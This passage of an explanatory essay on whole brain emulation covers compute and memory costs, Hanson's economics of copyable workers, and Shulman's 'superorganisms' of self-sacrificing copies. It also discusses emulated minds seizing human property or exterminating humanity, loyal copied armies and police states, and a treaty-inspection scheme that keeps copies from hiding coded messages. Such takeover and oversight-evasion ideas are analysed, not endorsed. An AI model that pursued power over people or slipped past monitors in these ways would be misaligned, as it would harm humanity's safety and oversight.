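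A scan would not reveal the rules by which connections change. The fly models leave these rules out and keep the connections fixed. The memo estimates that a million laboratory measurements of the rules would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. Researchers would pay most of this cost only once, but every new founder would need a new scan.

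If scanning a person costs billions and copying the resulting file costs almost nothing, early emulations will probably descend from very few people. Sandberg (2014) makes this point in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* about futures in which scanning is the last required technology to be developed.

### The computing load

In the roadmap's estimates, as AI Impacts (2015) lists them, the computing power needed to run an emulation depends on the level of detail. Simulating a network of spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ operations a second. Adding the electrical behaviour of each neuron's membrane raises this to 10²², and adding chemical concentrations inside the cell raises it to 10²⁵. The roadmap's forecast was that supercomputers would reach these levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044. They passed the first level in the 2020s, so that forecast was slightly early.

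Zanichelli and colleagues considered two models. The simpler one uses the same kind of neuron as the 2024 fly model. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and gives it synapses that weaken with use and then recover. The memo calculates from the data behind their report that the detailed model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The true requirement could be higher, because some researchers think that a neuron needs hundreds of compartments, and both models leave out neuromodulation and the long-term changes that form memories.

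Synapses account for about 98% of that load, because the program updates all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second. Most of those updates achieve nothing, since a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second. A better program would update each neuron at every step but each synapse only when a spike arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the cost of such a program:

operations per second = *aN*/Δ*t* + *bFNp*

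Here *N* is the number of neurons, Δ*t* the time step, *F* the number of spikes per neuron per second and *p* the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron once takes *a* operations, and handling one spike at one synapse takes *b*. The memo's figures are about 345 for *a* and 100 for *b*. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike a second and 2,000 synapses per neuron, updating the neurons takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and handling the spikes takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The total is about 45 times lower than before.

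The memo measures hardware in H100s, AI chips that Nvidia launched in 2022. An H100 can perform at most about 130 trillion operations a second on work of this kind, so roughly 2,400 of them would have enough computing power for one emulation at human speed.

### Why memory sets the number of chips

Those 2,400 chips could not hold the emulation. A synapse that is doing nothing still has a strength and a target that the computer must store, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The memo's headline figure is 20,000 chips per emulation, which together hold 1.6 petabytes. Its own estimate of the memory needed is more than twice that, and the difference depends on compression:

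| Assumption | Memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes per synapse, no long-term learning | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| 32 bytes per synapse, with long-term learning | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| The same, with less precise numbers | about 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| The same, without the weakest half of the synapses | about 1.75 petabytes | 22,000 |

The figure of 20,000 therefore assumes that engineers can delete about half of the founder's synapses without changing the founder. The assumption is reasonable because many synapses are weak, but nobody has tested it on a detailed model of a brain. If it is wrong, each copy needs about 44,000 chips.

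Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, but for the simplest kind of neuron and with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, so the two estimates agree partly by luck.

Better chips will help less than their peak speeds suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, these rates multiply computing speed by about 240, memory speed by about 10 and link capacity by about 5.

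In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons in 2024 on 14,000 GPUs (the H100 is a type of GPU). They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed, taking about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity. According to Schons, it was slow mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another.

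### How fast a copy could think

The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to compute each step, and at *N* times human speed they have 100/*N* microseconds. If 20,000 chips share the work, each handles 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, each chip performs about 1.5 billion operations per step, which takes an H100 about 11 microseconds.

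| Speed relative to a human | Time available per step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | none |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | none |

The memo concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed on this hardware, but not at ten.

Even five times human speed looks too high, because the chips must also read and update synapses in the time that remains. Suppose engineers have removed half of the synapses and each of the rest receives one spike a second. By the memo's figures, each spike makes the chip read and write about 64 bytes, so every chip must move 270 gigabytes a second to run at human speed. An H100 can move about 3,000 gigabytes a second, but only 10 to 30% of that when the data are scattered across its memory, as synapse data would be.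 At that rate, the emulation could run at between one and about three times human speed. If neurons fire three times a second on average, it might not keep up with a living brain.

More chips would raise the limit. With 100,000 chips per emulation, each chip would handle a fifth as many neurons and synapses, and ten times human speed might be possible. The tenfold speed-up that many scenarios assume therefore depends mostly on money. A hundredfold speed-up would also be limited by communication delays, because a message's round trip between chips takes about a microsecond, which would use up the whole time step at that speed. Engineers could reduce this problem a little by sending spikes in batches, since spikes in a real brain often take a millisecond or more to reach distant neurons.

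An owner with a fixed stock of chips can run emulations faster only by running fewer of them. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run at close to human speed, and the later estimates support this.

### How many copies, and at what price

The memo takes its figures for the world's supply of AI chips from a forecast called *AI 2027*. If every one of those chips ran emulations, they could support these numbers of copies:

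| End of year | World supply, in H100 equivalents | Copies at 20,000 chips each | Copies at 44,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 410 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 910 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 2,300 |

With 1% of the world's chips at the end of 2026, an owner could run about 20 copies. A clan of a thousand copies would take half the world's chips. These figures are rough because the forecast counts chips by computing power, and emulations would run out of memory first. They also assume today's hardware, which nobody expects to still be in use when the first human is emulated.

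At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a copy on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous use. If it runs at three times human speed, each hour of its thinking costs about $13,000. The memo compares this with a skilled professional at $200 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the emulation would cost 40 times as much for the same amount of thinking, so at present prices nobody would copy workers to save on wages.

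Power is a further expense. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts before cooling.

### What could make copies cheaper

Simpler neurons would raise the speed limit. Simulating a neuron like those in the 2024 fly model takes at most 40,000 operations a second, compared with about 3.5 million for the five-compartment kind, so each step would take about 0.1 microseconds instead of 11. But simpler neurons would hardly reduce the number of chips needed, because nearly all the memory is used for synapses.

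Other estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower. Joseph Carlsmith, working for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it. His central figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which eight H100s could supply. AI Impacts estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ from the amount of communication inside a brain.

Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, though his figure is often read as the amount needed for an emulation. One of his methods starts with the computing power engineers need to reproduce the function of one part of the brain, even if their version works differently inside, and scales it up to the whole brain. A program of that size might match a founder's abilities without having the founder's memories or character, which depend on the particular synapses. Even at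 one byte each, storing 170 trillion synapses would take the memory of more than 2,000 H100s.

Specialized hardware has the same difficulty. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons and compute only when spikes arrive. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have as many neurons as a human brain, but it would take more than 1,300 to have as many synapses. The five-compartment neurons would also be awkward to run on these chips, because their voltages keep changing between spikes.

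Distillation might save the most. An operator would run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a much smaller neural network to do the same. If the brain divides neatly into regions, the network could learn from the activity of each one; otherwise it would have to learn from outward behaviour, which carries far less information. According to the memo, distillation could probably capture a person's responses over the next few seconds, but it is much less certain to capture how beliefs and memories develop over years. Recording even one year of a copy's life at human speed would cost $350 million at present prices.

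A distilled copy would also be only a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because it would reproduce a person's outward behavior but not the internal processes behind it. The copies cheap enough to run by the million might therefore be the hardest to predict if they held power.

### Spare hardware and the first success

Salamon and Shulman pointed out that the number of copies that appear at the start depends on whether computing power is the last requirement to be met. Sandberg explored this with a model that drew random dates for three achievements: enough affordable computing power, a working scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a program. In each of 100,000 runs, emulation arrived at the latest of the three dates, and he calculated how many emulations a million dollars would pay to run at that point.

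If computing power is the last requirement to be met, a project with a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion will at first barely be able to afford one emulation, and more copies will follow gradually. If a company with 100,000 H100s reached this point today, it could run five copies. If its computing power then grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate the forecast gives for the world as a whole in 2027, it could run about 30 after two years.

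If neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars buys fewer than a thousand emulations in most runs, but several billion in a quarter of them. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which combine an unexpectedly simple brain with decades of further growth in computing.

Computing power came last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last most often, in 51% of runs. He says the model mostly combines his own guesses, so these percentages do not establish which of the three will come last. The model also assumes that memory will be plentiful long before computing power is, which the later estimates contradict. Since memory has improved more slowly, the model probably overestimates how much spare hardware there would be.

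The world already has far more computing hardware than it needs to emulate a fly. A fly-sized model fits on a single modern GPU, but nobody yet knows how to set its parameters. When somebody completes a faithful fly emulation, there will be enough chips to run tens of millions of copies. There is no such surplus for human brains yet. But the longer the neuroscience takes, the more hardware will be available when it is done, so slower progress in neuroscience could lead to a more sudden change.

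Sandberg adds that people would get less warning if neuroscience, rather than computing power, is the last obstacle. If computing power is the last obstacle, convincing emulations of smaller animals would appear years before human ones, whereas a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after the public has stopped paying attention. Thousands of microscopes working on one brain would be hard to hide, which offers some protection, but not if somebody has scanned a brain in advance and stored the images until the neuroscience is ready.

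A gradual start could also speed up without new chips. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to include needless detail, because researchers would not yet know what they could safely leave out. Once an emulation worked, researchers could remove one feature at a time and test the result. The 20,000-chip copy uses about 20 bytes for each remaining synapse. If two bytes proved to be enough, and the processing required fell by the same proportion, the same chips could run ten times as many copies as soon as the new software was ready.

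## Economic models: what happens when workers can be copied

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation costs more than almost anyone whose job it could do, so the economics becomes interesting once the price has fallen. Hanson has written about the economics of emulation since 1994, and in 2007 he called himself the only economist to have explored it in recent years.

### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson starts by imagining a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would have to find its own job and friends, but it would have her skills and could earn a lawyer's wage. She agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living on that wage. If wages are high enough, she agrees even if the copy must borrow money to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

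Each new copy of an emulated lawyer adds a lawyer to the market and pushes the wage down. Copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest she would accept, though the wage cannot stay below the rent on her hardware. One capable lawyer willing to keep copying herself until then is enough, because her copies can fill every vacancy while lawyers who hold out for more lose their work. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of her. Trades in which no emulation has trained would follow more slowly because a copy would first have to learn the work, but a lender could support it while it did.

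Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation) that once engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A review also called *The Age of Em* (2016) discusses whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and suggests that Hanson hints at 50%. If subsistence costs $10 a day, a worker would have 10 cents a day left over at 1% and $5 at 50%.

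Extra pay for talent would mostly disappear too, since the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. In a passage of the book reproduced by Econlib, an economics website, Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. He assumes that enough emulations agree to be copied and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. The second assumption could easily fail. In his 1994 essay, Hanson had already suggested that a clan of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to keep its price up. A clan with a rare skill could then earn well above its rent until another clan learned the skill.

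### When copying starts to pay

No one will copy workers to save on wages until an emulation's hourly cost falls from $40,000 to the $200 that a skilled professional charges. This 200-fold fall requires about 7.6 halvings, which would take about 15 years if computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumes in his growth model.

| Running cost to reach | Fall needed | Halvings | Years, at one halving every two years |
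|---|---|---|---|
| $200 an hour | 200-fold | 7.6 | 15 |
| $20 an hour | 2,000-fold | 11 | 22 |
| $1 an hour | 40,000-fold | 15.3 | 31 |
| $1 a year | 350 million-fold | 28.4 | 57 |

The last row shows a figure Hanson has used as an illustration. Prices may fall more slowly than he assumes. If they fell only as fast as memory speeds have risen, 1.6-fold every two years, they would take about 23 years to reach $200 an hour.

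The first people worth copying would be those whose time is already most expensive. A founder whose work is worth $10,000 an hour to an employer would be worth copying once the hourly cost of running a copy had halved twice, but someone whose work is worth $20 an hour would be worth copying only after eleven halvings.

### Why the economy would grow faster

An economy can build a second factory in a year or two, but it has to wait about twenty years for new people to staff it. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out what happens when it can build the staff as well. His model starts from a standard equation for total output:

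*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *M*ᶜ

*A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, including emulations. The model also assumes that capital never wears out, that anything newly built is immediately useful, and that investors always put their money where it earns most.

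At first, intelligent machines cost too much and nobody builds any. Wages rise with output per person, as they do now. Once such machines pay for themselves, investors build more of them until one earns the same as an ordinary computer of equal price:

wage = (*i* + *d*) × *P*

Here *P* is the price of the computer, *i* is the interest rate and *d* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The formula gives the rent an owner must charge to cover interest and the hardware's loss of value. If *i* and *d* are constant, wages fall as fast as computer prices, so they halve every two years. The lawyer example gives the same result.

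If general technology improves at rate *t* and the human population grows at rate *n*, the economy's steady growth rate is

(*t* + *an* + *cd*) / (1 − *b* − *c*) before machines replace workers, and

(*t* + (*a* + *c*)*d*) / (1 − *b* − *a* − *c*) afterwards.

Hanson sets *a* at 0.25, *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.02, with *t* at 1% a year, *n* at 1.5% and *d* at about 35%. With these values, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45% once workers can be copied, so the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. The top of the fraction becomes five times as large because cheaper computers mean cheaper labour. The bottom shrinks by half because the economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output.

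The first effect is more sensitive to the model's assumptions. If computer prices are held constant, the same formulas show growth rising only from 2.9% to 4.3%. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Hanson finds that raising all three exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. And if technology improves with experience, even a small shift from human to machine labour can make growth keep accelerating rather than settle at a steady rate.

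None of the steady versions gives a doubling time of weeks. *The Age of Em* bases its estimate of a few weeks on two other arguments. One uses the time that factories today need to produce their own mass in goods. The other extrapolates from two past jumps in the economy's growth rate, which are very little evidence for a third. By Hanson's reckoning, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Those jumps were about 250-fold and 67-fold, and another in that range would cut the doubling time to between 3 and 12 weeks.

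Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, calls this the book's craziest claim. He argues that zoning alone could prevent it, as could shortages of land or raw materials, and in *Hanson's Predictions* he takes "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016) that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry, and that a city or nation that could dominate the world by removing its bottlenecks would have a strong reason to remove them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks growth can never jump again, but it doesn't show how large the next jump would be. A factory that can double its mass in weeks still needs mines and power stations that can keep up.

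### A thousand founders

Today the best surgeon can perform only a limited number of operations, so the second-best surgeon also finds work. Copying removes that limit. Suppose hardware rents for $100 a day, the best founder's copies finish 100 tasks a day, and the next best founder's finish 95. Competition among the best founder's copies pushes the price of a task down to $1. The second founder's copies then earn $95 a day and cannot pay their rent, so a 5% difference in ability leaves the whole trade to the best founder's vast clan of copies.

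Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports his estimate as a few hundred to perhaps a thousand founders, with clans of billions or even trillions. In 1994 he thought the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job if scanning stayed expensive or early copies ran very fast, because of their head start in experience. He added that delaying the technology would make this worse, since cheaper computers would increase the head start.

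He describes the winners as about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He infers from research on what makes workers productive today that the winners would tend to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, calm, married, religious and early risers. They might work 12 hours of each day they experience. They would also be comfortable making "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

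The 1994 essay explains how this market would select for values as well as abilities. When wages fall, the founders who keep multiplying are those who find life worth living even when it is hard. Lenders speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay. In the longer run, the market rewards whatever gives a line of copies the highest return on its investments. Emulations that are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground, as do those that copy themselves for pleasure and run out of money. Emulations that regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take gambles that others refuse. Raising children is a poor investment when adults can be copied, so the desire for children gradually becomes a handicap.

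Economic reasoning works well for traits like these, which affect earnings or the willingness to copy, but it doesn't predict a founder's other values. If a lawyer wins her market by being 5% faster, a billion copies inherit her politics, loyalties and attitude to power, whether or not these help with contracts. With so few founders, chance would determine much of what the emulated population believed. The growth model leaves out values altogether. It also assumes that debts are repaid, property is safe and no one is large enough to set prices, so it cannot represent a clan that stops trading and seizes power.

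### Hughes and the question of who is poor

James Hughes, a bioethicist, called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. The two then argued by email, in an exchange published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes thought Hanson was advocating a world in which most humans lose their jobs and the market eliminates any emulation that wants a union. He proposed a basic income, limits on copying, and a law reserving at least 30% of every emulation's computing time for its own enrichment.

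Hanson replied that he was forecasting, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is simplest to analyse. He also asked whom Hughes wanted to help. An emulation on subsistence wages is poor, but its clan may be among the richest groups alive. Humans would have far higher incomes than emulations, but they would also need far more to survive. Hughes said he wanted to move money from rich to poor in any case. He conceded that whether to treat a clan as one rich person or many poor ones was a serious problem, and wondered about a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

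How well humans fared would depend almost entirely on what they owned. In Hanson's model, their wages eventually become negligible, but their incomes rise quickly if they keep a constant share of the world's capital. Hanson advises people to acquire other assets in advance so that they don't depend on their wages. Hughes had little confidence that this would protect most people, and Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that many might not do it and would then demand that politicians rescue them. Hanson thought taxing copies and compensating the losers would be better than a ban.

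Hanson's best argument against wage regulation is that it would be hard to enforce. Suppose hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and the law sets a minimum wage of $100. An emulation named John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies would complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in the world that could run emulations efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise wages more than tenfold.

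The argument depends on very cheap hardware. Ten thousand hidden copies running on present chips would use more electricity than many countries do, so early regulators would have a much easier job than the ones Hanson imagined. Rules on copying would be most practical before hardware prices fell.

### Would the copies be docile?

Caplan's main objection, in his 2016 review for Econlib, concerns who gets copied. He asks why employers who can choose anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He expects owners to treat the copies as slaves and motivate them with threats of pain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports Caplan's later reasoning that most people and legal systems would not regard emulations as human, and that humans would at first control whose brains they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in.

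Hanson answers that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour, and employers who need creativity, careful thought or initiative use other methods. He also sees little profit in enslaving emulations once free ones work for little more than their rent.

That last point is weaker in the early years. While chips are scarce and an emulation earns far more than it costs to run, its owner keeps the difference. The incentive to enslave emulations would therefore be strongest when they were newest and had the fewest legal protections. Caplan may be right about those years even if Hanson is right about productivity.

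Judgments of Hanson's *The Age of Em* depend partly on how docile emulations are assumed to be. Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages of the book and judged it 80% wrong. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, recalculated that figure as 63%, or 31% without the disagreements that came from picturing emulations as robot-like. Docility would also affect who held power, because obedient copies would carry out their owners' wishes, while ambitious ones would eventually act on their founders' values.

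### Competition from AI built from scratch

Hanson's scenario needs a long period in which human-like minds are the cheapest way to get work done. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In a talk of the same name, Hanson explained that he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in their fields how far AI had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human level, which implied that the rest would take another two to four centuries. AI has since progressed faster than that.

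Hanson offers a second defence in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He considers it very unlikely that one team will invent a general AI that immediately does every job better than anyone else, as critics often imagine, because innovation in computing has usually come in modest steps. If AI takes over jobs one at a time, emulations could still do the rest, and he thinks the scenario remains relevant even if emulations earn only 10% of the world's income.

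This answers the claim that AI would make emulations worthless overnight, but emulations would still have to compete with AI on price. Hanson's growth model treats all intelligent machines alike, so the wage in any job falls to the cost of the cheapest machine that can do it. If AI did a professional's hour of work for $2, an emulation would have to become 20,000 times cheaper to compete, which takes 14 halvings instead of 7.6. Emulations would be left with the jobs where an employer needed a particular person's judgement or trustworthiness, and employers looking for those qualities might choose quite different founders than employers looking for fast lawyers.

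### Would they respect other people's property?

Hanson hopes that humans will retire comfortably, but this requires emulations to keep paying dividends to people who are slower than they are and no longer useful to them. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that this hope is too optimistic because emulations would find a way to take all of humanity's income, and humans would then die out unless the emulations gave them welfare.

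Caplan makes a similar point with arithmetic. Fast emulations might live through a hundred generations in one calendar year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that none did would be 0.995^100, or about 61%, so humans would face a risk of roughly 40% a year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. After their public debate in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson had put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

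He first gave his reason for hope in 1994. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because they would wonder which group was next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore recommended that emulations share banks, courts and neighbourhoods with humans, and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

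Copying weakens both protections. Short people have no leader and no way to agree on a plan, whereas a clan of copies has a common past, knows exactly who belongs to it, and may hold a large share of the world's jobs. A few dozen clans could reach an agreement that would be impossible among billions of strangers. Friendships with humans would also suffer. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a person, so it would experience nearly seventeen minutes for each second a human friend spoke.

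## Evolutionary reasoning: groups of copies that act as one

Copies of the same person may agree on a plan but refuse to carry it out if it requires some of them to be deleted, because people usually want to survive. Shulman's 2010 paper argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the group's sake. Biologists use the same term for ant colonies. Shulman has no data on emulations, so his argument depends on each step of his reasoning being correct.

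Biologists explain self-sacrifice with Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping relatives spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is how closely the helper is related to those it helps, *B* is what they gain and *C* is what the helper loses. Sisters in an ant colony have an *r* of up to 3/4. The cells of one body have an *r* of 1, and many of them die routinely for the body's benefit. Copies of one emulation would also start with an *r* of 1, so Hamilton's rule suggests that selection would favor self-sacrifice within a clan of copies. But the clan's first members would inherit feelings that evolved in people, who almost never had relatives that close, so they might be as attached to their own lives as anyone else. The strength of selection depends on *B*, which Shulman expects to be very large.

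### What a group gains by accepting deletion

People lose output to fatigue, distraction, boredom and sleep. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines an hour at her best but averages 60 over a 16-hour waking day, which is 40 an hour over the full 24 hours. An employer who saves an emulation of her at her best, and runs only short-lived copies of that state, gets 100 lines from every hour of computing, two and a half times as much.

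For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting one copy learn the background and then saving it again. If the programmer spends three hours reading a client's code, the employer can start 200 copies that already know it, assign each one a half-hour repair to the code, and delete them afterwards. Anything a copy discovers is lost unless it leaves a note, so the method works best on jobs that divide into separate pieces.

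Sotala mentions that editing out the effects of boredom and fatigue could also produce rested workers. If that worked, emulations that refused deletion could be almost as productive as those in superorganisms, which would lose much of this advantage.

Shulman thinks copying minds in their peak state might raise output only once, whereas better education could keep raising it. The mass trials he proposes for brain edits would also work for teaching methods, and the best pupil in each round would become the template for the next.

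Suppose the copies' results vary with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of 1,000 copies will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so each round adds about 3.2%, and 20 rounds add almost 90%. With a million copies per round, the total gain would be about 160%, so using a thousand times as much hardware would less than double the gain. Real gains would be smaller, because test scores partly reflect luck and good ideas for new methods would run out.

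Because losing copies are deleted, the experimenter needs hardware for only 1,000 copies at a time. If every losing copy had a right to keep running, 20 rounds would require hardware for about 20,000.

Some of the new methods would work only on descendants of the founder who was tested. The more common such methods are, the further ahead a superorganism would get, because rival clans could not use its results. The superorganism would also profit from these methods more easily. An improved emulation that copied itself freely would soon drive its own wage down to the rent on its hardware, leaving little to pay for further research. But members who shared the group's aims would limit their numbers without needing a court to make them.

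### Copies with known loyalties

The same techniques could produce reliable motives. Every copy of a saved state starts with the same loyalties, so testers can put copies through psychological tests and staged crises while observing the emulated brain directly. Because no copy remembers what happened to the others, testers could stage a bribe in a thousand different ways, and each copy would face it for the first time. They would then put copies of a trusted state to work and use resets to limit value drift.

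Suppose that 5% of guards turn against their commanders over a year of continuous service, and that doubts build up at a steady rate. An army of a million would have 50,000 disloyal guards by the end of the year. If the commanders reset every guard each night, only about 140 would turn on any given day, and they would have to find one another before that night's reset.

Resets do not fix a weakness already present in the saved state. If the testers missed an argument that would win this person over, an enemy who found it could quickly win over most of the army. An army of a million different people is harder to lead but also much harder to subvert all at once.

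The guards would also wake each morning knowing nothing that had happened since the save. Somebody would have to brief them, and whoever wrote the briefing could deceive the whole army. Even guards with stable loyalties might serve a usurper who told them that the old leader had died and named a successor.

### Why competition would favour superorganisms

Once copying has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, emulations with even a 5% advantage can take over a whole occupation. A 2.5-fold advantage would leave emulations that insist on surviving unable to pay their rent. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily become most of the emulated population in an unregulated market.

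A government could ban superorganisms, but it would have to worry about countries that did not. Suppose two economies start equal in size, and one permits superorganisms and doubles every month while the other doubles every two months. After a year, the first is 64 times as large and may be able to disarm the second. With doubling times of 18 months and three years, the same lead takes 18 years to build, which leaves far more time for treaties or policy changes. Shulman's argument about rival states therefore depends heavily on his assumption that economies might double in weeks, one of the most disputed claims in Hanson's economics.

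Shulman thinks these pressures would tend to make superorganisms predominate unless a singleton controlled them. A regulator might instead try to break up any group that became too strong. But a participant in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* pointed out that a monopolies commission able to overcome any challenge to its authority would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

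### A war that costs 90% of the population

Shulman imagines two military powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of people who each care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population.

A first strike gives each of the self-concerned people a 90% chance of death. If survival is all they care about, they should favour striking only if they think waiting is even more dangerous. Members of a superorganism face the same 90% chance of deletion, but they regard it as they do the deletions of an ordinary working day. The group can restart the lost members from saved states once it has built new hardware with the spoils of war.

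A population cut to a tenth needs about 3.3 doublings to recover. If the economy doubles every four weeks, recovery takes about 13 weeks. If it doubles every 18 months, recovery takes five years, during which any third power could attack. The group would also have lost most of its computers, which it would mind even if no member minded dying. In Shulman's example, therefore, fear of death would no longer restrain an attacker, but fear of losing hardware or of being weak afterwards still might. The saved states would have to survive the retaliation, so an enemy that could find and destroy them would still have a strong deterrent.

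### Armies, police and treaties

Dictators today depend on soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If copies of one tested, saved state filled the army, the bureaucracy and the police, that check would disappear. Shulman imagines as many as one police copy for every other resident. Such a force could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction and enforce limits on copying. It could uphold a liberal democratic constitution as firmly as an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The outcome would depend on who chose the saved state and what that person cared about.

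The police state would have to wait for cheaper hardware. At 20,000 H100s per copy, one officer for each resident of a country of 10 million would take 200 billion chips, about 5,000 times the world supply forecast for the end of 2026. A ruler with only a few dozen copies would have to use them to command ordinary people or other machines, and the people could still refuse orders.

Copies might also make treaties easier to enforce. Suppose two hostile states, each governed by its own superorganism, want to ban a dangerous technology. Neither wants the other's inspectors in its laboratories, because they would also learn its military secrets. Shulman proposes joint teams containing copies from both sides, which would work like this:

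1. The team runs inside an open-source program designed to protect its members from tampering.
2. All members see the same sensor data, and each has its own way to alert the outside world to a violation.
3. Messages must be short and public, so that nobody can hide a code in them.
4. The program regularly resets the team to a saved state, which erases whatever secrets it has learned.

The limit on messages matters because betraying a secret takes little information. About 36 bits can specify a location on Earth to within 100 metres. If inspectors can report only "all clear" or "violation", each message carries at most one bit, and a string of false alarms would attract attention.

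The hardware is the least secure part of the scheme. If the host state owns the chips, it might alter them to give the inspectors false information, even if both sides had carefully checked the program. The two states would need computers that both trusted, and building those could be nearly as hard as inspecting the laboratories.

Shulman suggests that enough agreements of this kind could join many superorganisms into a global singleton. He thinks they would want one because unrestrained competition would force each to adopt any edit that raised productivity, even if it risked insanity or changed values. Competition in space could be as wasteful, since colonists might evolve to use nearly all the resources they reached to travel faster, which Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons.

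But the values of emulations might already have changed a good deal before any singleton formed. Shulman therefore thinks humanity might do best to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations carefully, so that the superorganisms that later agree on a world order still have humane values.

### Would people accept deletion?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that Relation R, not personal identity, is what matters in survival. He defined Relation R as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness consists of direct mental links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being 8, but a chain of such links through the years between still connects her to that child.

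Suppose an operator saves an emulation at nine o'clock, starts copies B and C from it, and deletes B at ten. C remembers everything up to nine, but nobody remembers B's last hour. If the chain of psychological connections may run back from B to nine o'clock and then forward to C, B survives as C and has only forgotten an hour. But if B's survival requires someone whose later life grows out of B's thoughts at ten, B has died. Parfit's theory applies much more clearly to moving an emulation to another computer than to deleting one of two copies.

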